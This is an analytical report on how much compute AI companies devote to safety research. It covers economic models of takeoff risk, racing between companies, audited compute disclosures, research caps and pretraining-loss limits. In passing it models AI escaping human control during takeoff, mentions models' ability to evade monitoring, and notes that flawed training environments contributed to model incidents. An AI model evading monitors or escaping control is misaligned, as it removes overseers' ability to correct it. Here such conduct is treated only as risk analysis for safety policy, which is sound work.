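The nearest figure from another company measures compute used for monitoring, not for safety research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure from an August statement by OpenAI about its new monitoring. At 20 percent overhead, monitoring half of a company's R&D compute would add 10 units to every 100, or 9 percent of the new total. A company that counted this monitoring as safety compute could report a higher share than Anthropic without doing any safety research.

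### Why a small share can be a large amount

Anthropic spent an average of about $340 million a week on compute in the first half of 2026 and about $750 million a week in the third quarter. If all of the 73 percent that didn't serve paying customers went to R&D, safety research's 6 percent share of R&D would have cost between $15 million and $33 million in the July week. At that rate, a year of safety research would cost two to four times as much as all of Anthropic's compute did in 2023.

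OpenAI pledged a larger percentage than Anthropic's, but the same kind of calculation suggests that it amounted to fewer chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so 20 percent would have been about 21,000. Anthropic had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025, and 6 percent of 73 percent of those is about 52,000, or roughly two and a half times as many. Both results are rough, because the fleet estimates and the percentages are from different dates and OpenAI may have counted chips on order. Even if OpenAI had delivered all 21,000, they would have made up only 1.2 percent of its compute by the end of 2025.

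Safety compute can also grow while its share of the total falls. Suppose a company's R&D compute quadruples in a year while safety's share drops from 12 to 6 percent. Safety compute doubles, while the compute for everything else grows 4.3-fold. Whether safety research is in a better position depends on what it has to do. Finding a flaw in a particular model takes a certain amount of compute, however large the company is. But if each more capable model brings new problems, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and the share matters more. Gan's economic model is based on the second view, and in it the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share alone. Safety knowledge would therefore grow more slowly in this example, even though safety compute doubled.

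### Which work counts as safety

Safety compute, narrowly defined, is compute used for research that makes models less likely to cause harm without making them noticeably more capable. A broader definition includes any research with a safety benefit, and the broadest also includes the classifiers and monitors that protect models in use. For example, a hypothetical company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for purely safety-related work and 12 for work that improves both safety and capability. It uses another 6 units for classifiers. Its safety compute is therefore 6, 18 or 24 units, depending on the definition.

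| Definition | Safety compute | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit only | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Any safety benefit | 18 | 100 | 18% |
| Any safety benefit, plus classifiers | 24 | 106 | 23% |

The percentage also depends on which total is used. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, R&D without capability benefits takes 4 percent of a company's total compute and capability R&D takes 64 percent. The company could truthfully say that safety-type research gets 4 percent of its compute or 6 percent of its R&D compute.

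Much of the work is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, was one of the main alignment techniques when OpenAI made its pledge, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Methods that help people judge difficult work can prevent a model from deceiving them, but they also give developers a better signal for training it on harder tasks. The automated alignment researcher is even harder to classify. In its September 2026 account of research acceleration, OpenAI pointed out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. A company could therefore count the compute used to build such a system as safety compute, even though the system would also speed up capability research.

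Dean and Larsen deal with this by classifying anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in that direction. They want a definition for rules that would limit capability research, which would give companies a strong incentive to relabel their projects. They think missing work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than including work that doesn't. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capability work, but it would prevent the company from using its remaining compute to improve safety.

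Under a strict definition, a limit on capability research would also cover projects that mix safety and capability work, so safety researchers working on human oversight would have to compete for chips with teams trying to build stronger models. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and suggests that companies instead publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then gain little from passing off capability research as safety research, because its competitors could use the results. Auditors would still have to check the records, and researchers might avoid using the company's best code in experiments that competitors could read.

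Anthropic's strict definition, which excludes mixed work, makes its 6 percent figure more credible in one respect, because a company trying to look generous would have included that work. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the mixed work used. The broader share would be 8 percent if mixed work used 2 percent of R&D compute, and 26 percent if it used 20 percent.

### Publications and staff as substitutes

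Without compute figures, observers have counted publications and employees. Published research is a poor guide because companies share safety results much more freely than methods that would help competitors. If 6 of every 100 results at a company concerned safety, and it published all of these but only a tenth of the rest, safety would account for 39 percent of its publications. A count of Anthropic's main research page misses the many safety results it puts on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to frontier language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

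The number of employees is a better measure of effort, but there is little data on it. In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Job titles are an unreliable way to identify who does safety work, since an engineer who trains models may spend half the week making them safer, while someone on a safety team may mostly improve a product.

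Staff numbers are also a poor guide to compute, because a team's share of a company's chips can be much larger or smaller than its share of the staff. If the 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team had received all of the roughly 21,000 chips in the estimate above, each would have had about 840, which would cost nearly $15 million a year at two dollars per chip-hour.

### Whether compute is what safety research lacks

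The Superalignment team is the clearest example of a compute shortage. It had researchers and a plan, but according to Kahn's source, a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. It still published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Groups that evaluate models have reported a related problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from rising compute costs, but also from the speed of AI development and the growing difficulty of measuring what models can do, two pressures that more chips would not relieve.

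People and ideas also appear to be scarce. A team of 25 is small for a problem that OpenAI considered a possible threat to human survival, and in its announcement the company urged machine-learning experts from other fields to join. OpenAI also said it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and needed scientific breakthroughs to find one. Extra chips help only if researchers have experiments worth running, as Tadepalli notes of AI research in general.

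Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough idea of what extra compute alone might do for safety research, although nobody has measured whether its exponents hold there. Raising safety's share of R&D compute from 6 percent to a third would multiply its compute by about 5.6. With the same researchers, safety research would then go about 2.2 times as fast if the exponent for compute is 0.45, or 1.7 times as fast if it is 0.3. Multiplying the research labor by 5.6 instead would make it 2.6 times as fast in the first case and 3.3 times as fast in the second.

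If AI agents can do research well, the case for giving safety teams more compute is stronger, because the teams can use it to run more agents. Agents are probably most useful for research with a clear measure of success, such as finding flaws planted in test models. People can't easily check an agent's judgment about whether a method would still work on a model smarter than its testers.

Time may be scarcer than any of these. In Gan's model, some safety knowledge accumulates without dedicated compute, as researchers study the models they already have. The larger this share, the more slowing capability research helps compared with adding chips. Gan also finds that safety compute is more useful early on, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in the process, when more capable models could do much of the safety research.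 That would depend on researchers being able to trust those models, which safety research is partly meant to establish.

A record of the safety projects a company turned down for lack of chips would be the best evidence of whether its safety researchers have enough compute. Former OpenAI staff have supplied part of such a record for 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's 6 percent figure doesn't show whether its safety teams have enough, because it would be the same whether they had all the chips they wanted or had asked for twice as many.

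## Whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety

A company that wants to give safety research a larger share of its chips has to take them from customers or from capability research. Gan's economic model compares the two sources by how much each reduces the risk of a catastrophe for the same loss of service to customers. The result depends heavily on how much compute customers could use once the company has finished its capability research. In the baseline version, taking chips from customers is better if they could then use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute. If they could use less, the company should take chips from capability research too.

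The model covers a hypothetical takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. A regulator looks for the shares that minimize the chance of humans permanently losing control over AI, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents a competitor that might otherwise take the lead.

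### From compute to capability

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It grows at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F), the productivity of research using a model of capability F, rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The exponent ε is the elasticity of progress with respect to research compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, close to the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace of progress to 0.5^0.5, or about 71 percent, of its previous level, instead of 50 percent.

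The delay is smaller than that suggests, because compute keeps growing. With ε = 0.5, the term (x·K)^ε doubles every 12 months, and its total over an 18-month period is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83. A company with half the research share has to reach the same total at 71 percent of the rate:

0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83, so t ≈ 22.1 months

The company finishes about four months late. If its compute didn't grow, it would finish seven and a half months late.

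### Danger and safety knowledge

The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the risk per month of having a model of capability F in use, since every month gives it new opportunities to escape control. The second, k(F), is the risk per step of capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. It grows at this rate, where s is safety's share of compute:

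dS/dt = 0.086 · [½ + ½·√(s/5%)] per month

A year of safety research at a 5 percent share of compute adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Half of the learning from this research needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so tripling the safety share makes learning only 37 percent faster.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower research lowers H by giving safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also raises H because the company spends more months exposed to the models it already has. In the baseline, the extra learning lowers H about five times as much as the longer exposure raises it. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer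 exposure would have the larger effect.

### Comparing the two sources

Taking chips from customers leaves x unchanged, so every capability arrives on its original date, but customers get less service during the takeoff period. If the chips come from capability research instead, x falls, which delays every later level of capability. Customers then keep their current share but wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become available.

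Gan values services by the square root of the compute that customers receive, adjusted for the quality of the AI model. Cutting customers' share of compute from 45 percent to i therefore reduces their services by a fraction 1 − √(i/45%). The regulator's limit of 11.5 percent on this loss allows a cut to 35.2 percent, which raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent. The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point from there. Services are in the units of Gan's model, which have no price in dollars.

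| Source of the extra point | Cut in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Cut per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use 95% of compute afterward | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use only 45% afterward | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking a point of compute from research delays the finish by only about three days and cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking a point from customers. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how useful the chips that research frees would be to customers. If customers could immediately use nearly all of them, even a short delay would hurt them a lot, and taking chips from them now would do less harm. If the freed chips would suit them poorly, which Anthropic warns in its filing could happen with specialized infrastructure, the delay would do them little harm.

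The two sources are equally good when finishing would raise customers' services by 34 percent. Services depend on the square root of the share, so this happens when the share after the finish, c, satisfies √(c/35.2%) = 1.343, or c = 63.5 percent.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. Safety research keeps 5 percent of compute after the finish, so customers can get at most 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, taking compute from capability research loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use.

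| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
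| Value of services rises with the 0.75 power of compute | 42.9% |
| Value of services rises with the 0.25 power of compute | 239.9% |

Anything that reduces the downside of delay strengthens the case for taking chips from research. When research has a large share of compute, such as 65 percent, losing one percentage point slows it less. The length of the takeoff period hardly matters, since the threshold stays near 61 percent whether the period lasts 9 or 36 months.

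The assumption about how customers value compute matters most, and it is also the part of the baseline that fits the evidence worst. The baseline uses a square root, which implies that a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about 2 percent. Gan cites estimates that demand for language-model tokens rises by only slightly more than 1 percent, which would put the threshold far above 100 percent. Those are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more once they have time to build products around cheaper models. Still, the estimates suggest that the baseline threshold of 63.5 percent is too low and that capability research should give up compute for safety in more cases than the baseline implies.

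Gan also applies the rule to Anthropic's accounts. When research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it is the better source of safety compute regardless of what happens after the finish. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't serve paying customers, so on those accounts extra safety compute should come from capability research. The large research share outweighs the effect of unmet demand. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, which by itself would favor taking chips from customers because they could use freed chips at once.

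This conclusion is fragile, because the 73 percent includes more than capability research and may partly reflect Anthropic's rapid growth. If we used OpenAI's 2025 share of about half instead, the answer would again depend on what happens after the finish. The model also describes a period that hasn't started.

### The case for spending early

By changing the shares of compute over time, the regulator can reduce the probability of catastrophe much more for the same loss of services. The table gives this probability when the full-speed risk is 75 percent and when it is 25 percent. Under every rule below the first row, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services.

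| Rule | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Constant safety share, paid for by customers | 58% | 16% |
| Two stages, paid for by customers | 52% | 14% |
| Twelve stages, paid for by customers | 51% | 14% |
| Twelve stages, research also cut, customers limited to 45% | 50% | 13% |

The two-stage rule gives safety 26 percent of compute until capability is 30 percent of the way to the end, and then returns safety's share to 5 percent. The twelve-stage rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reaches 5 percent at the halfway point. Because progress accelerates, these early stages take up most of the 18 months. In the model, capability reaches the 30 percent mark after about 12 months and the halfway point after about 15. Three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months, so these rules build up knowledge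 before most of the danger arrives. They are also demanding, since the two-stage rule cuts customers' share of compute by almost half for a year.

Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when safety research happens early, because 5 percent of compute is eight times as many chips at the end of the period as at the start, and each chip serves a better model by then. But in Gan's model, a 5 percent share produces as much safety knowledge in the first month as in the last, despite the difference in chips. If learning grew with the number of chips, the case for doing safety research early would be weaker.

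It would also be weaker if better models made safety research more productive. In the baseline, they make capability research ten times as productive but don't improve the productivity of safety research. Gan calculates that safety research's compute should grow relative to customers' only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. A tenfold rise would exceed that threshold but might still not be enough, because safety knowledge gained late can prevent less of the danger.

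### Assumed risks

These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which calls risk assessment subjective. The 25 percent matches one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The drops from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent both come from applying a 49 percent cut in cumulative hazard to the starting risk. The same cut lowers a starting risk of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The funding threshold doesn't change with the starting risk, because it depends only on how the two sources compare.

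The 49 percent cut also depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, which nobody has measured. Gan estimated this from the same worked example, in which a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, by treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. If such a pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage rule would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause reduced it to 30 percent, the rule would leave it at 43 percent.

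The results depend even more on the baseline's assumption that all danger stops when the takeoff period ends, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps to make its successors safe. Gan also tries a version in which the monthly risk continues at a quarter of its final level and then declines as knowledge grows. Full speed then gives a 96 percent probability of catastrophe, and a constant safety share with compute taken from customers gives 85 percent. If the monthly risk continues at its full final level, both probabilities are above 99 percent. The funding threshold never rises above about 66 percent in these cases. The model is therefore a better guide to which source of compute to use than to how much the extra compute would reduce the risk.

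It also assumes that safety and capability work are separate. To test this, Gan supposes that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. If a regulator has to fix the shares without knowing about this spillover, the risk can be almost 6 percentage points higher than if the regulator knew. Without spillovers, not knowing how productive safety research is raises the risk by less than 0.3 points. The spillover speeds up progress and reduces the loss to customers, so a regulator who knew about it could assign more compute to safety. By this analysis, a regulator would need to know about the mixed work that Anthropic leaves out of its 6 percent figure.

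### When companies race

A fixed deadline can't capture how real competitors react to each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies the same equations to three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company chooses its own research share, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

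A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains N because each company counts only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total. The second term is what a company loses by falling behind. If a rule slowed all three companies equally, their odds would stay the same and all the danger would be counted, so a cut of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

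The racing companies put 50 percent of their compute into research and face a 75 percent risk, which is an input because Gan chose κ to produce it. The best common rule would cut research to 0.06 percent, stretch the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than the 51 percent that early safety spending achieves with no delay in the one-company model.

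Competition also makes a minimum share for safety less effective. When Gan's model requires every company to give safety 25 percent of its compute, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls to 54 percent. By the same equations, it would fall to about 46 percent if research stayed at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The real loss is probably smaller, because companies in the model lose no revenue when they stop serving customers. Still, taking safety compute from customers works as intended only if something also limits research.

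*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model without customers. Companies divide their resources between speed and safety, so any increase in safety slows research. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a competitor's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below that number of companies it can also make AGI safer.

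The models differ on how much one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university school where two of the three economists work, a credible commitment to move more slowly should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model of the race, when one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its competitors cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, which achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction from a common rule. If the prize were less valuable, smaller cuts could make competitors speed up.

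The effect of additional competitors is also unsettled. Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier built a model in which more competitors make a race less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause companies to deploy too early, but also to wait too long so they can learn from others' experiments. Cheaper compute doesn't reliably improve safety either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that it can reduce safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe, whereas a large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety by giving it a comfortable lead.

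Some models assume that only time can improve safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competing companies and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, whatever either company spends. When the danger of going beyond the threshold is low, the companies always race. When it is high, they hold back without regulation, because each wants to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since one can then build a large lead before the other can respond.

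## Publishing, auditing and capping compute use

Companies have more reason to hold back if they can check that their competitors are doing the same. To make such checks possible, the AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026 that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute and that an outside auditor verify the account. Companies could then promise to cap the share for capability research, or a government could require a cap. Lifland (2026) argued for these disclosures in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week later.

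### How a disclosure would work

The process starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the entry also identifies the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer traffic, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. The log omits the text of conversations that customers don't allow the company to keep.

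The company then converts all chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. AI systems and human reviewers classify the jobs. They count jobs that mix safety and capability work as capability research.

A public report, perhaps every two weeks, would give the resulting shares, the conversion ratios, the methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capability research, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If mislabeled projects made up 10 percent of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one. If they made up 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and 97 percent over six. Someone would still have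 to recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor must check that the chips it can see did what the company says and that the company is using no others. The scheme's main weakness is hidden or misreported compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20 percent for capability research could be using 26 percent. With an elasticity of 0.45, its research would go about 13 percent faster than the report implied.

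Legal penalties could make misreporting less attractive. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53, and later move it to financial filings or a mandatory report with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in accounting standards create loopholes, and that badly designed standards could discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, a rule that counted safety monitoring toward a company's compute limit would give the company a reason to monitor less.

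Auditing a cooperative company is easier than checking a rival country, because the auditor can at least start from the company's own logs. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify today or in the near future. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites.

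### What a cap would do to research

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two invented disclosures, neither of which describes a real company. One has no cap, and the other shows chips moved away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Example without a cap | Example with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
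| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the chips go to customers, who get about 2.7 times as much compute as before. Compute for research without capability benefits grows by the same factor. The cap applies to the first two rows together because traffic that a company trains on helps improve its models. Their total falls from 66 to 20 percent.

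Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough idea of the effect. If research labor stays the same, a cut from 64 to 20 percent multiplies the speed of progress by:

(20/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.59

Research would therefore run at about 59 percent of its former speed. Comparing the two totals of 66 and 20 percent gives 58 percent. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.45, research would run at 71 percent of its former speed, and with 0.7 it would run at 44 percent.

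All these results probably understate the slowdown, because a cap would also reduce research labor. The computing power used by AI agents that write code and run experiments for capability research counts toward the 20 percent. If agents did all the research, labor and experiments would shrink together, and research speed would fall to 31 percent, in proportion to the chips.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details. The delay depends mainly on how much compute research would otherwise get, how fast the company's total compute grows, how far away the explosion is and how much of the research labor comes from agents.

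A simple calculation shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose capability research would otherwise get 64 percent of a company's compute, and the total grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has. A 15 percent cap cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, and growth makes up for this after about 12.6 months. The delay in capability is shorter, because research continues in the meantime. If the explosion would otherwise come after 18 months, Gan's equation for capability, with an exponent of 0.45 and time in years, gives:

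0.52 × (1.87^t − 1) = 1.87^1.5 − 1, so t ≈ 2.2 years

That is a delay of about nine months. If agents did all the research, the exponent would be 1 and the delay would be about twelve months. A year is therefore plausible, but near the high end for a company growing this fast. Slower growth in compute would lengthen the delay.

Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement.

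Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10 percent cap throughout the period when AI is automating research, from conditional pacing, which applies only when a risk assessment or test result justifies it. IFP, a US think tank, favors conditional pacing. It proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This would avoid slowing useful research before there is a clear danger. But someone has to choose the thresholds and measure whether a company has crossed them, and a company might cross one before anyone notices.

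### The software overhang

A simpler policy would delay large training runs without restricting the rest of a company's research. Lifland's main objection is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. These would accumulate as a "software overhang", a stock of progress that no large model yet uses. When the delay ended, a company could apply all of it at once.

The overhang could be large. If large training runs stopped for a year while experiments continued at full speed, Epoch AI's central estimate of software progress implies that the next run would need only about a tenth of the compute to match the previous one. Larger data centers would add to the jump in capability. Evaluators and safety researchers would have an extra year to study the older models, but might then face a much more capable one with little warning. Competitors could also steal the new methods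 or learn them from departing employees, and use them without waiting.

A cap on research compute reduces this stock. If software progress ran at 59 percent of its normal speed, a year of it would yield a factor of about 4 instead of 10.

The cap also creates an overhang, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. When the cap ends, a company can move its chips back to capability research. In the example above, research would immediately go 1.7 times as fast as under the cap. This is less abrupt than the release of a software overhang, because the company would still have to run the experiments it had missed. But it could devote much of its recovered compute to one large training run, so ending the cap gradually would be safer than ending it suddenly.

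Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang isn't a decisive objection to a delay. The delay does net harm only if the burst of progress afterward does more damage than the extra time prevented. A government might also keep the limit in place or lift it slowly.

Lifland also argues that almost any limit on AI development requires knowing how companies use their chips. If a government has to approve training runs, an auditor must confirm that no unapproved run is happening elsewhere. If a company promises not to use a new model for its own research until a certain date, the auditor must check every internal job and any use of outside models. Disclosures would therefore be useful even to people who reject a research cap.

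### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit on what models have learned instead of on the compute that companies use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability, and loss measures how well it predicts text that it didn't see in training. For a text of N tokens:

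loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 49.7 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.68 to about 50.7 percent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it conveys the same information.

Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" when their loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One milestone could be a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

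Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, while a count of training operations does not. This matters because capable models no longer need the largest training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often far less.

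OpenAI's data also suggest that a limit might take effect soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the models that OpenAI had released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate but seven weeks at the recent one, which would leave little time to agree on a limit or develop new monitoring methods. The trend may be less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI used a small set of test data from its own code. Toby Ord also suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the shape of the curve, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

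Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss data and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

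Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can easily make the reported loss worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and settings in which models practice) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also expects companies to use the time to find better training methods, which is another instance of the overhang problem.

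Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first model has a loss of 0.70 per token, the second has a loss of 0.54 and looks much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. An auditor would still have to check training code and data for signs that a company had manipulated the result.

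Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a given level of loss rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the overall open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. That is broadly similar to the effect of the research cap in the example, though the two calculations measure progress differently. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies, especially if they respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

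Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite these problems, because it would set a standard that companies could improve later. But they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems without crossing the limit. Kaplan would combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

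### Amodei's proposed legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a broader law based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving its successors without human control), and pacing of the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, calling this "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

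The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which better models speed up research, but a company could continue its research with the older model. Suppose a new model would increase the company's effective research labor by 25 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, using it would make software progress 13 percent faster, so the company would lose only about 7 to 10 days of progress by waiting. If the new model would double research labor, the company would lose 19 to 29 days. The wait therefore slows a company more as AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. The wait also creates an overhang, because a finished, more capable model is ready for use as soon as the period ends.

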